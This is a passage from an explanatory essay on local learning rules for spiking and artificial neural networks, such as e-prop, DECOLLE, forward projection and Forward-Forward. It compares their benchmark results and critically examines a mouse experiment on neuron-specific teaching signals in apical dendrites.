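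*Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues, 2025) adapts e-prop to larger networks by using the fact that neurons spike rarely. A typical cortical neuron fires about three times a second, so in a simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a synapse goes about 3,000 steps between spikes. The new version updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using a stored history of the postsynaptic neuron's sensitivity and learning signal. It matched the original on the earlier tasks and learned to classify N-MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits recorded as spikes.

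The simulation ran efficiently with up to two million neurons, but this test measured running time, not learning on a harder problem. The original rule also assumes that the learning signal returns from the output neurons instantly. With realistic delays, the signal arrives after the sensitivity it should multiply has changed. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues corrected for this by storing the sensitivity and pairing each late signal with the value from the right moment. A synapse in a brain would need some equivalent of that stored value.

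E-prop is simple enough to run on specialised hardware, such as the neuromorphic chip in *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2*. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* uses a variant of e-prop to teach a spiking network robot-arm movements from a single example, after training it on related movements.

### Estimating future errors from present ones

All these rules keep a record of past activity until the error arrives. Generalized latent equilibrium, a model from Ellenberger and colleagues, predicts the error instead. Like predictive coding, it starts from an energy that sums each neuron's squared mismatch with its input, but it learns continuously, without separate phases.

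In a network of leaky neurons running in continuous time, the exact error for a neuron is a fading average of the errors that will come back to it in the future. The model replaces this average with an extrapolation from the present:

estimated error = e(t) + τ × (rate of change of e at time t)

Here e(t) is the error arriving from the layer above, and τ is the time constant of the neuron's leak. If e changes at a constant rate, the estimate equals the fading average exactly. If e is a sine wave, the estimate has the right timing but is too large by a factor of 1 + (ωτ)², where ω is the wave's frequency in radians per unit of time. This factor is close to 1 for slow waves, but it is 2 when ωτ is 1 and 10 when ωτ is 3. Ellenberger and colleagues found that the oversized fast parts mostly average out if the learning rate is small enough.

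Extrapolation cannot reliably estimate the lone neuron's gradient at step 1. The present state does not indicate whether the last input will be 0 or −1, so no estimate can be right in both cases. The method depends on errors changing smoothly compared with the neurons' time constants.

Real neurons can apparently extrapolate in this way. An adapting neuron responds partly to how fast its input is rising, which shifts its output earlier. In the model, a second population of such neurons carries the errors, with the two time constants swapped so that the error path undoes the delays of the forward path. With these errors, the chain of two leaky neurons learned the task that ordinary backpropagation had failed to learn. Backpropagation's instantaneous errors had become misaligned in time with the inputs that caused them.

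Ellenberger and colleagues also tested layered networks of neurons with different time constants. The networks received their input as a stream and learned as it arrived. The tests used MNIST-1D, a set of noisy one-dimensional signals in which only a randomly positioned quarter of each sample carries information, and Google Speech Commands, a set of one-second recordings of spoken words.

| Network | How it learned | MNIST-1D | Speech Commands |
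|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized latent equilibrium | locally, during the sequence | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Gated recurrent network | BPTT, after the sequence | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Temporal convolutional network | backpropagation, whole sequence at once | 96.7% | 92.3% |
| Layered network without memory | backpropagation, whole sequence at once | 65.5% | 88.0% |

The local model came within a few points of networks that had access to the complete recording. The errors still pass down through backward weights, which should match the forward ones. Performance barely suffered while the angle between the two sets of weights stayed below 30°, which weight-learning schemes such as those of Akrout and colleagues can achieve. But fixed random feedback did poorly in the deeper networks.

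The same group later gave the approximation a firmer theoretical basis in *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (Brandt, Haider and colleagues, 2026). They derive the exact continuous-time counterpart of BPTT from an energy of this kind, then change a few terms to make it local in space and time. According to EBRAINS's *From brains to AI*, the Bern team and partners at Yale University are designing circuits that would implement the model directly in hardware.

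## DECOLLE, a spiking network with a separate loss at every layer

E-prop and the other rules for networks with memory try to estimate how a neuron affects the top-layer loss. Deep Continuous Local Learning (DECOLLE), the spiking network of Kaiser and colleagues, avoids that estimate by giving each layer its own loss, which the layer's neurons affect directly. Training lowers all these losses at once, and in practice the top layer's loss falls too.

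### A random classifier for each layer

The idea came from non-spiking networks. In *Deep supervised learning using local errors*, Mostafa, Ramesh and Cauwenberghs (2017) attached a simple classifier to every hidden layer. The classifier multiplies the layer's activities by a matrix of fixed random weights to get one score per class, then compares the scores with the correct label. The error passes back through another matrix to the layer's neurons and changes their incoming weights, but does not reach the layers below.

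Since the classifier's random weights never change, the layer can lower its loss only by changing its activities so that the classifier can tell the classes apart. The next layer then receives activities that are already partly sorted by class. In the experiments, the local classifiers became more accurate with depth, so later layers were building on earlier ones even though no error passed between them. The method beat feedback alignment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and approached the accuracy of backpropagation. It also moves much less data in and out of a chip's memory, because it doesn't have to keep activities for a backward pass. The random classifiers take almost no storage, since the hardware can regenerate each one from a single 32-bit seed.

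### Traces that the neuron already has

DECOLLE applies this scheme to spiking neurons, which adds the problem of time. In steps of one millisecond, the network updates two traces for each presynaptic neuron j:

Qⱼ(t+1) = β Qⱼ(t) + (1 − β) Sⱼ(t)

Pⱼ(t+1) = α Pⱼ(t) + (1 − α) Qⱼ(t)

Here Sⱼ is 1 if neuron j fires at that step and 0 otherwise. Q is a fading record of the spikes and represents the current at the synapse. P smooths Q as a cell's membrane smooths incoming current. With α and β both 0.5, P is 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.19 over the four steps after a single spike, and then fades.

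The membrane potential of neuron i is

Uᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Pⱼ(t) − ρ Rᵢ(t) + bᵢ

and the neuron fires when Uᵢ reaches zero. R is a fading record of the neuron's own spikes, so the term ρR makes it harder to fire again straight away, and b is a constant.

Neither P nor Q contains the weight wᵢⱼ, so if we ignore R, the derivative of Uᵢ with respect to wᵢⱼ is Pⱼ, which the network already computes in order to run. All synapses from neuron j can share the same P if they have the same time constants. A neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses then needs only one trace, whereas e-prop keeps a separate trace at each synapse.

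### The surrogate gradient and the weight update

Like e-prop, DECOLLE replaces the unusable slope of a spike with a surrogate gradient, σ′(U). DECOLLE's surrogate is 1 when U is within 0.5 of the threshold and 0 otherwise. Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuroTrain*, a survey and benchmark of training rules for spiking networks, that BPTT with surrogate gradients is probably now the most widely used way to train such networks directly.

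Each layer has its own readout Yₖ = Σᵢ gₖᵢ Sᵢ, with fixed random weights g, and its own loss, ½ Σₖ (Yₖ − tₖ)², where tₖ is the target for readout unit k. The update is

Δwᵢⱼ = −η × [Σₖ gₖᵢ (Yₖ − tₖ)] × σ′(Uᵢ) × Pⱼ

This is a three-factor rule, with the sum in brackets as the modulating signal.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with potentials of 0.3 and −0.2, so only the first one fires. One readout unit receives their output through weights of 0.5 and −1, so Y is 0.5. If the target is 1, the readout error is −0.5, and the two neurons receive error signals of −0.25 and +0.5. With P = 0.4 at a shared input, the weight onto the first neuron increases by 0.1η and the weight onto the second decreases by 0.2η. The second neuron's weight changes even though it didn't fire, because it was close to firing. If its potential had been −0.8, the surrogate would have been zero and its weight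 would not have changed.

Kaiser and colleagues found that the shape of the surrogate matters little in DECOLLE, although others had reported that it matters in BPTT. This is probably because BPTT multiplies surrogate slopes across many layers, so the products can shrink towards zero or grow very large, while a DECOLLE update contains only one slope.

### What DECOLLE leaves out

DECOLLE sets two groups of terms to zero. The first is the effect of a layer's weights on the losses of the layers above it. The second is the effect of a weight on its neuron's refractory record R, which depends on everything the neuron has fired so far. Training includes a penalty that keeps firing rates low, so R stays small and ignoring the weight's effect on it causes little error.

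The loss at each step depends only on the spikes at that step, so every factor in the update is available immediately. The network can change its weights every millisecond, and a layer doesn't have to wait for the layers above it, so there is no update locking between layers. Unlike BPTT, DECOLLE needs no memory for learning beyond what the network uses to run, however long the sequence is.

DECOLLE can remember an input only as long as its neurons' states last. The neurons with adapting thresholds used in e-prop bridge longer delays, but they need a trace at every synapse, which Kaiser and colleagues consider too resource-intensive for large convolutional networks.

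### Feedback over a single step

The weight gₖᵢ connects neuron i to the readout unit, so using it to send the error back to neuron i is a small case of weight transport. Kaiser and colleagues therefore used separate feedback weights in their experiments. They made each one by multiplying the corresponding g by a random factor drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, setting negative factors to zero. A feedback weight then never has the opposite sign to its g, although its size usually differs. In the example above, factors of 1.3 and 0.6 would change the two error signals from −0.25 and +0.5 to about −0.33 and +0.3, so both synapses would still change in the right direction.

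DECOLLE's feedback weights match the signs of its readout weights but not their strengths, in imitation of chips that mix analogue and digital circuits. On such a chip, an engineer can give a connection the same sign in both directions, but manufacturing differences make the strengths unequal. The readout weights never change, so the signs have to be matched only once, before training. Copying signs alone failed in the 26-layer spiking ResNet of Goupy and colleagues, where errors passed through many mismatched layers. In DECOLLE an error crosses only one set of feedback weights, so the mismatches can't compound.

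### Gestures and digits

The main test was DvsGesture, a set of 1,342 recordings of 29 people making 11 hand and arm gestures. The recordings come from a dynamic vision sensor, a camera that reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole frames. Kaiser and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers on half-second slices of the recordings.

| Model | Training | Error | Iterations |
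|---|---|---|---|
| DECOLLE | local, at every step | 4.46% | 160,000 |
| C3D, a larger network without spikes | BPTT | 5.46% | 320,000 |
| SLAYER, a spiking network | BPTT | 6.36% | 270,000 |
| IBM EEDN | offline, for IBM's TrueNorth chip | 8.23% | 64 million |

With an extra filter that combines its outputs over a sliding window of time, the IBM network's error was 5.51%.

This result shows that a network can do well on this task without sending any error between its layers. It does not show that local learning is better than BPTT. The gap between DECOLLE and SLAYER is about five or six of the 288 test sequences, the networks differed in more than their learning rules, and SLAYER's figure comes from an earlier paper.

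On N-MNIST, the third layer's error was 0.96%, or about ten mistakes on a test set of 1,000 recordings, 100 of each digit. Kaiser and colleagues could not compare this with BPTT, because training the same network that way would have taken too much memory. They note that researchers dispute whether timing matters much in N-MNIST, which was made from still images.

In the gesture network, the first layer's classifier was fairly inaccurate, and the second and third did better. Using more than three convolutional layers brought no significant improvement.

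### What a short learning channel costs

Baldi and Sadowski's proof that hidden layers cannot generally reach a minimum applies to layers that receive no information about the target. Every layer of DECOLLE receives the label, so the network has a learning channel, in which the error passes through only one matrix to reach each layer. But this channel carries the gradient of the layer's own loss. In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, reversing the sign of the outgoing weight v₁ reversed the correct change to w. A local readout would deliver the same error for either sign, because it does not depend on v₁.

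A layer trained this way can even destroy information that later layers need. Suppose the input x is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the target is its absolute value. The first layer has a single linear neuron, h = wx, and a local readout with a fixed weight g. The average local loss is

(g²w² + 1) / 3

Whatever the value of g, the loss is smallest when w is 0, because the readout cannot produce an absolute value from h. Training therefore shrinks w until the neuron is silent. A second layer with two rectifying neurons could have computed max(0, h) + max(0, −h), which equals the target when w is 1. Once w reaches 0, the second layer receives the same input for every example and can do no better than outputting 2/3 every time.

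Real layers have many neurons, and some of them will usually keep information that their own classifier doesn't use, so the damage is rarely this complete. Caviglia and colleagues call the problem "weak coupling" between layers. It may explain why using more than three convolutional layers did not help, though Kaiser and colleagues did not test this. It also fits the language-model results of Wu and colleagues, in which the disadvantage of a label loss at each layer grew with model size.

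### Letting later layers have some influence

One remedy is to let the readout learn. In the example, suppose w starts at 1 and g at 0.5. If g is fixed, w shrinks to zero. If g also follows the gradient, it reaches zero first and w settles at about 0.87, so the second layer can still use the signal. Caviglia and colleagues list several successors of DECOLLE, including a family with trainable classifiers and a method called STDL, which places the loss at the end of a block of several layers. A loss after the second layer would solve the example completely, but errors would then have to propagate within the block.

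In synthetic gradients, which Jaderberg and colleagues proposed in 2016, each layer has a small module that predicts the error signal from the layer's activity and the label, so the layer can update immediately. When an error later arrives from above, it corrects the module. This gives lower layers delayed information about the later ones, but the network still has to send errors down. Kaiser and colleagues describe DECOLLE as a kind of synthetic gradient that never receives this correction. They suggest that an occasional outer loop of training could adapt the random readouts to the rest of the network.

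Forward projection, a newer method, tries to keep information about the input in every layer. O'Shea and Rajendran (2026), in *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection*, give each hidden layer the target

z̃ = g(aQ) + g(yU)

where a is the activity arriving from the layer below, y is the label, Q and U are fixed random matrices, and g is now a nonlinear function. A target made from the label alone would be the same for every example of a class, and a layer that matched it would lose all the differences between those examples. The term with a preserves them. The layer then finds its weights by ridge regression, a standard formula for fitting a linear prediction, after one pass through the data. No gradient descent is involved, and no signal travels backwards even within a layer.

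The table gives test accuracy on four tasks. In local supervision, each layer has its own classifier and learns by gradient descent.

| Task | Forward projection | Local supervision | Forward-Forward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 86.3% | 83.1% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Recognising gene promoters in DNA | 81.8% | 79.7% | 75.3% | 87.4% |
| Diagnosing heart attacks from electrocardiograms | 86.5% | 86.1% | 69.4% | 94.9% |
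| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 48.4% | 13.1% | 54.8% |

Backpropagation was better on all four, and the networks were small, as its CIFAR-10 score shows. Forward projection did better when data were very scarce. With up to 40 training images per class, it gave the best results on chest X-rays and retinal scans, where backpropagation either fitted noise in the images or failed to fit them at all.

### Learning from forward passes alone

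Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm also gives each layer its own loss, but its signal is less informative than DECOLLE's. DECOLLE's readout compares a layer's activity with every class, whereas Forward-Forward's goodness score only separates correct pairings of image and label from incorrect ones, which Wu and colleagues describe as essentially a two-class problem.

They also prove an upper bound on the harm done when layers interfere with each other by learning at the same time. The bound applies to weights close to their starting values and limits the layers' average distance from their lowest losses. One part of it shrinks steadily, but the other doesn't. An upper bound cannot prove that learning gets stuck, but in their experiments the loss did fall quickly and then level off. DECOLLE's layers also learn simultaneously, and Wu and colleagues expect that local label losses could have the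 same problem.

Some newer versions score far above the 31–42% on CIFAR-10 that Wu and colleagues measured for goodness-based methods. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 89.37% for a 17-layer network that learns how to assign a layer's channels to classes. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 49.87%, compared with 61.8% for backpropagation. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports 50.38% on Tiny ImageNet and 71.60% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its goodness score also measures how channels vary together at several scales. With a score for each channel separately, the same network reached 43.25% on Tiny ImageNet. These results suggest that much of the original algorithm's weakness lay in its score, since a richer score greatly improved accuracy without any errors passing between layers.

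Removing the backward pass doesn't necessarily save time or energy. In the tests in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025), Forward-Forward came within 1.1 percentage points of backpropagation on small fully connected networks, but took 4.1 to 7.4 times as long and used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy. Its memory use was about the same. Using the network is also slow, because the original algorithm needs a separate forward pass for each possible label.

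*Traces Propagation* combines forward-only learning with the traces of spiking networks. The input and the correct label pass through the same network in parallel, and each neuron keeps a separate fading trace of its spikes for each. At every layer, the rule pulls the input trace of an example towards the label traces of its own class and pushes it away from those of other classes. The network therefore needs no classifiers at its layers, only one extra matrix that converts the label into a signal of the right size for the first layer. This saves the most memory in deep networks with many classes. The saving over a rule like DECOLLE is smaller on hardware that can regenerate DECOLLE's random readouts from a seed instead of storing them.

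The rule is local in space and time but not across examples, because it compares each example with others in the same batch. Unlike DECOLLE, it cannot learn from one example at a time.

### How the local rules score against BPTT

*Traces Propagation* also compares the rules on spiking benchmarks. SHD consists of spoken digits converted into spikes, and DVS-CIFAR10 is a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with a dynamic vision sensor. TESS is another rule that compares each layer's activity with the label through a fixed random projection. The table gives test accuracy.

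| Rule | N-MNIST | SHD | DvsGesture | DVS-CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPTT | 98.45% | 83.23% | 98.56% | 76.40% |
| E-prop | 97.90% | 80.79% | not tested | not tested |
| DECOLLE | 96.27% | 62.01% | 95.54% | not tested |
| TESS | not tested | not tested | 98.56% | 75.00% |
| Traces Propagation | 97.33% | 81.80% | 98.18% | 71.39% |

The networks for N-MNIST and SHD had a single hidden layer, with recurrent connections for SHD. The networks for the last two tasks had nine layers and were convolutional, except that DECOLLE kept its original three convolutional layers.

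DECOLLE no longer beats BPTT on gestures once BPTT trains a deeper network. TESS matches BPTT on gestures, so local losses can work at nine layers, at least on an easy task. DECOLLE's weakest result is on SHD, where timing matters most. E-prop also ignores the routes through other neurons and still scores 19 points higher, so ignoring them can't explain the gap. DECOLLE's fixed random readout may be part of the reason, because e-prop learns its output weights.

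These figures are a rough guide. The DECOLLE and e-prop scores on the first two tasks come from a separate study. The Traces Propagation scores are averages of the top five of ten runs, using the best test accuracy each run reached during training, so they are higher than a user should expect.

Recent benchmarks compare learning rules more fairly. In *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran BPTT, feedback alignment, e-prop and DECOLLE on the same network designs for N-MNIST and the TIMIT speech recordings, and found a trade-off between accuracy and biological plausibility. The NeuroTrain benchmark of Caviglia and colleagues covers more rules and eight datasets, using the same software and automatic search for good settings. The first set of runs took about 850 hours of graphics-processor time, but each experiment lasted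 only 20 passes through the data, and e-prop ran on its own single-layer network while the other rules used several layers. Caviglia and colleagues don't treat the results as a definitive ranking, and warn that a shared set-up may not show each rule at its best.

Local rules may be most useful for adjusting a trained network on a small device. *Traces Propagation* describes a network trained on spoken commands from many people, which recognised 81.6% of a new user's words. Training it further on one recording of each word from that user raised this by 10 points, and using all the available recordings raised it by 15.7. Accuracy for the other speakers fell from 79.7% to about 75%. A network without the earlier training reached only 10–13% from the same recordings. Hardware for such learning is also becoming more efficient. *Lonic* (2026) presents a chip design that trains spiking networks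 with four-bit numbers, and each layer still learns by comparing a projection of its own activity with the labels.

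## A test in mouse cortex of teaching signals for single neurons

DECOLLE and most of the other rules described so far give each hidden neuron its own signal. Simulations can show that such signals work, but not that brains use them. The best-known teaching signals in brains are neuromodulators such as dopamine, which reach large groups of neurons at once. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in a March 2026 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from them works but is inefficient, because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". Weight and node perturbation need extra trials for the same reason.

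A neuron-specific teaching signal is hard to recognise even in a recording. In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, the same output error required opposite changes depending on the outgoing weight v₁, and in an animal nobody knows v₁. If part of a neuron becomes more active whenever a mouse makes a mistake, that activity could be a correct instruction to the neuron, a wrong one, or something unrelated to learning. Valerio Francioni, who worked in Harnett's laboratory, compares the problem to recording the brain of someone learning the piano. The recordings would show changes that accompany learning, but not which neurons to manipulate to improve the person's playing.

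*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that avoided the problem by making the outcome depend directly on chosen neurons. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the numbers below come from the January 2025 preprint. The team looked for teaching signals in one part of the cell, the apical dendrites, because of a theory developed over the previous two decades.

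### Why the signal might arrive in the apical dendrites

Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Their basal dendrites branch close to the cell body, and a long apical trunk extends towards the surface of the brain and ends in a tuft of branches. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of dendrites and their possible uses in AI, reports that the basal branches receive mostly feedforward sensory input and the apical branches mostly feedback from other areas. Signals weaken as they travel along a dendrite, so feedback can build up in the tuft with little effect on the cell's firing. Strong enough input there triggers a calcium spike, which lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds and can make the cell body fire a rapid burst.

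In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) proposed that this layout lets a neuron keep its error separate from its activity. They saw two difficulties with the alternative, a separate set of error neurons. Each hidden neuron would need its own error neuron or circuit, and nobody had found such pairs in the cortex. An error neuron would also have to represent positive and negative errors by firing above and below some baseline rate. As learning reduced the error, random variation in the neuron's firing would flip the sign more and more often, so synapses would strengthen when they should weaken.

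In their model, each of 500 hidden neurons has a basal compartment for the image and an apical compartment for feedback from the output neurons. Training alternates between a forward phase, in which the network sees only the image, and a target phase, in which a teaching current also pushes the output neurons towards the right answer. At the end of each phase, each hidden neuron averages its apical voltage over the last 20 to 30 milliseconds and converts it into a number. If this number is 0.6 without the teaching current and 0.7 with it, the neuron should become more active, and its basal synapses change accordingly. With random feedback weights, the network classified MNIST digits better than a network with no hidden layer. The separate compartments stop errors from disturbing activity, but the model still needs two phases, as equilibrium propagation does.

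### Bursts as a second signal on the same axon

A cell that has received a teaching signal in its dendrites also has to pass it further down. Payeur, Guerguiev and colleagues (2020), in *Burst-dependent synaptic plasticity can coordinate learning in hierarchical circuits*, suggested that it does so by bursting. They define an event as either a single isolated spike or a burst, meaning two or more spikes in quick succession. Their rule for the synapse from neuron j to neuron i is

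change in wᵢⱼ ∝ (Bᵢ − P̄ᵢ Eᵢ) × (recent events in neuron j)

where Eᵢ is 1 when neuron i produces an event, Bᵢ is 1 when that event is a burst, and P̄ᵢ is the fraction of the neuron's recent events that were bursts. If P̄ is 0.2, a burst strengthens the synapse by 0.8 units and a single spike weakens it by 0.2. When 20% of events are bursts, the two effects cancel. If apical input raises the share to 30%, the average change per event is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.1, and if it lowers the share to 10%, the average is −0.1. Feedback therefore sets the sign of learning without having to change how many events the neuron produces.

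The axon carries both messages, and the receiving synapses separate them. In the model, forward synapses weaken with rapid use, so a burst has little more effect than a single spike. Feedback synapses strengthen with rapid use and respond mainly to bursts.

Payeur and colleagues first trained a spiking network on XOR, with five pools of 2,000 pyramidal neurons each. For harder tasks they replaced each pool with one unit and let the feedback weights learn by a Kolen-Pollack rule. The error on CIFAR-10 was 20.1%, similar to backpropagation in a comparable network. Node perturbation did not reach a good score in a reasonable time. On ImageNet the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 56.1% of images, which was much better than with fixed feedback weights but worse than with backpropagation. These results are little evidence about single cells, because the networks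 used pools of neurons or units that stood for pools. Payeur and colleagues note that averaging over many neurons could require very large networks, and that averaging one neuron's activity over time would slow learning.

The rule of Payeur and colleagues also has trouble with a teaching signal that stays on. In *Single-phase deep learning in cortico-cortical networks*, Greedy, Pemberton and colleagues (2022) presented each XOR input for 8 seconds. The rule worked when teaching and plasticity were off for the first 7.2 seconds and on for the last 0.8 seconds. It failed when the teaching signal was on throughout, because the running average P̄ then included the teaching signal and no longer reflected what the neuron would do without it.

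Greedy and colleagues fixed the baseline and used two feedback pathways, one carrying bursts and the other carrying all events. Suppose a neuron in the layer above produces 10 events per second, and 20% of them are bursts when there is no teaching signal. A burst pathway with weight 1 and an event pathway with weight 0.2 then each carry a signal of 2. The pathways have opposite signs, so they cancel in the lower neuron's apical dendrite. If a teaching signal raises the burst share to 30%, the burst pathway carries 3 while the event pathway still carries 2, and the difference of 1 is the error. As in Abel and Ullman's scheme, the comparison happens at a single moment. A local rule learns the cancelling weights by reducing whatever voltage remains in the dendrite, although the argument that it finds the right values assumes periods without teaching. The network learned MNIST and CIFAR-10 even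 with random feedback weights.

Hu and colleagues go too far in presenting dendritic learning as a way to do without a global error pipeline. The dendrites can receive the error, but something still has to calculate it and send it there, and in all three models it originates at the output. In Baldi and Sadowski's terms, the apical dendrite is the last part of a learning channel.

### Giving each neuron a known role

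Francioni and colleagues trained six mice. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed under a two-photon microscope, which can image cells deep in living tissue. They imaged layer 5 pyramidal cells in the retrosplenial cortex, where that layer is within the microscope's reach. The cells contained GCaMP7f, a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell.

In each mouse the experimenters picked 8 or 10 neurons with clear signals, and a random number generator divided them into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A computer then controlled the angle of a striped pattern on a screen:

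angle depends on (mean activity of P+) − (mean activity of P−)

A mouse had 28 seconds to turn the stripes to horizontal and earn a drop of sugar water. The experimenters set the threshold so that activity recorded before the task would have reached it in half of trials.

The outgoing weight of each neuron is therefore known. In a mouse with ten chosen neurons, it is +1/5 for every P+ neuron and −1/5 for every P− neuron. The brain could not copy these values from a synapse, because a computer connected the neurons to the screen and the experimenters had assigned the weights at random.

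The mice succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. A general rise in arousal could not explain the improvement, since the two groups of neurons sat side by side, started out equally active and had opposite effects on success. Either more activity in P+ neurons or less in P− neurons would have worked, and the mice mostly reduced P− activity while P+ activity stayed level. MIT's article describes some neurons as receiving instructions to ramp up, which fits the preprint's data only loosely.

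### Subtracting the cell body from the dendrite

A spike in the cell body travels back up the dendrites, so calcium in the apical trunk mostly follows the cell's own firing. To find out what the dendrite added, the team recorded each neuron 15 times a second at both the base of the apical trunk, which served as a stand-in for the cell body, and a point just below where the tuft branches.

For each neuron, they plotted the size of every dendritic event against the size of the matching cell-body event and fitted a straight line. An event's residual is its recorded dendritic size minus the size the line predicts. If the line predicts 5 and the recorded size is 7, the residual is +2 and the dendrite amplified the event. If the recorded size is 4, the residual is −1. These residuals have no linear relation to the size of the cell-body event.

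Several checks suggest that the residual is more than measurement noise. In about a fifth of 466 neurons, the activity of surrounding cells over the previous two seconds predicted whether the dendrite would amplify an event with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Anaesthesia, which probably reduces feedback to the apical dendrites, lowered the residuals. The residuals of all recorded neurons together also distinguished successful from failed trials, with 63% accuracy in the two seconds after the outcome and 57% in the two seconds before it, compared with about 50% for shuffled data. These signals are weak but were consistent over 83 sessions.

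### Opposite signals in the two groups

The central test sorted two-second windows of the task by whether the error, the distance from the target, was growing or shrinking. If every neuron received the same single number, the dendrites of both groups of neurons should have responded alike. The table gives the average residual in standard deviations.

| Condition | Error | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
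|---|---|---|---|
| Normal task | shrinking | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Normal task | growing | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Dendrites inhibited | shrinking | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Dendrites inhibited | growing | −0.02 | 0.00 |

In the normal task, the dendrites of P+ neurons were relatively more active when the error shrank, and those of P− neurons when it grew. The pattern held in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both cases, so their own firing rates do not explain it.

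The difference between the groups is only about 0.15 standard deviations, and the very small p-values (below one in a million) overstate the evidence for it. Six mice can have at most 30 P+ neurons between them, yet the test uses a sample of up to 292, so it must treat the same neuron on different days as separate cases. The pattern appeared in all six mice, which is better evidence. If either direction were equally likely in each mouse, this would happen 1 time in 64.

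Francioni and colleagues also report that the sign of a neuron's dendritic signal predicted how its overall activity changed during learning. The idea that these are teaching signals depends heavily on this link, because a teaching signal should come before a change in the neuron it instructs. The preprint states the link in its abstract and discussion but gives much less detail about it than about the difference between the groups.

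### Switching the dendritic signals off

To test whether learning needs these signals, the team used a second set of mice. A class of inhibitory cells in layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex, suppresses the apical dendrites of the pyramidal cells below. Using optogenetics, the team gave these cells a light-sensitive protein and switched them on with an LED throughout the task.

The difference between P+ and P− neurons disappeared (lower half of the table), and the residuals no longer distinguished successful from failed trials. The mice did not learn. Their success rate was 51% in the first eight days and 56% in the next six, neither significantly different from chance.

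Besides removing the teaching signal, the light reduced the rate of events in the cell bodies to about a fifth of normal. The experimenters reset the threshold under the same light, so the task was no harder at the outset, but these mice had to learn from neurons that were mostly silent. Any learning rule that multiplies by postsynaptic activity would slow down, with or without an error signal in the dendrites. The experiment shows that the mice could not learn while the inhibitory cells were active, but not whether they lacked the neuron-specific signal or simply enough activity to learn from.

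### How far the result reaches

The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so they were the output layer of this task, where credit assignment is easy. No neuron in the analysis was known to contribute only through other neurons. Francioni and colleagues say that further experiments are needed to show whether the cortex calculates errors separately in each layer or passes them between layers. According to Payeur and colleagues, feedback that trains a hierarchy must steer plasticity, travel alongside the sensory signal, match the forward connections, and stay roughly proportional to the error. The mouse data are mainly evidence about the first of these requirements.

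The experiment could not measure a gradient's size either. Within each mouse, the chosen neurons' influence on the screen differed only in sign. Under backpropagation, a neuron with twice the influence should have twice the error signal, but testing that would require unequal weights in the computer's formula.

Even the sign of the dendritic signals fits backpropagation imperfectly, because the signals followed the change in the error over time, not the error itself. If a mouse held the stripes 30 degrees short of the target, the error would be large and steady, so backpropagation would keep sending a strong signal, while a signal that tracks change would be zero. Activity is always too low before the target is reached, so a true gradient would push P+ neurons up and P− neurons down the whole time. The recorded signals instead reversed whenever the stripes changed direction. Francioni and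 colleagues think their results could also be consistent with target propagation, in which the dendrite would carry a desired activity for the cell body.

The dendritic signals may reflect the network's current activity rather than teach the neurons. The computer calculates the error so that it shrinks exactly when P+ neurons become more active relative to P− neurons. If neurons with similar activity share input to their apical dendrites, the dendrites of P+ neurons will tend to be more active at those moments even without a teaching signal. Matching the activity of each cell body does not rule this out, since the shared input comes from other cells. Neurons outside both groups showed the same pattern as the group whose activity theirs resembled, which fits both explanations equally well. Francioni and colleagues accept that the signals may partly reflect moment-to-moment computation. I would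 put more weight on the teaching interpretation if the signals on one day reliably predicted each neuron's change on the next.

 

The source of the signals is also unknown. Candidates include feedback from higher areas, local circuits and dopamine, and a neuron-specific signal could also arise through learning from a broadcast one. In the 2025 thesis *Driving Temporally Precise Learning in Individual Premotor Neurons using Closed-Loop Neurofeedback*, Scherrer recorded from zebra finches, which learn their song by trial and error. A computer played a burst of noise depending on the activity of one arbitrarily chosen neuron in a 10-millisecond window of the song. Every bird learned to raise or lower that neuron's firing in the window, sometimes by up to 200 spikes per second, while the firing of neighbours whose activity did not correlate with the noise stayed the same. The noise was a broadcast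 signal, so learning can single out one neuron even if no teaching signal encodes its role in advance, provided the brain can correlate each neuron's variations with the outcome, as perturbation rules do. The mice could have learned the roles of their P+ and P− neurons in this way.

The mouse experiment does not specifically test the burst models, because it recorded 15 frames per second. Each frame covers about 65 milliseconds, too long to separate the spikes within a burst. Tang (2025), the mouse study's second author, measured bursts directly with electrodes in the visual cortex of awake mice for the thesis *Top-down and bottom-up interactions for cortical bursting*. The bursts came very soon after a stimulus appeared, and ordinary visual patterns drove them more strongly than patterns designed to engage feedback. Inhibiting layer 1 reduced the share of bursts only modestly. These results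 fit poorly with any model in which apical input decides whether an event becomes a burst, although the mice were viewing images and not learning a task.

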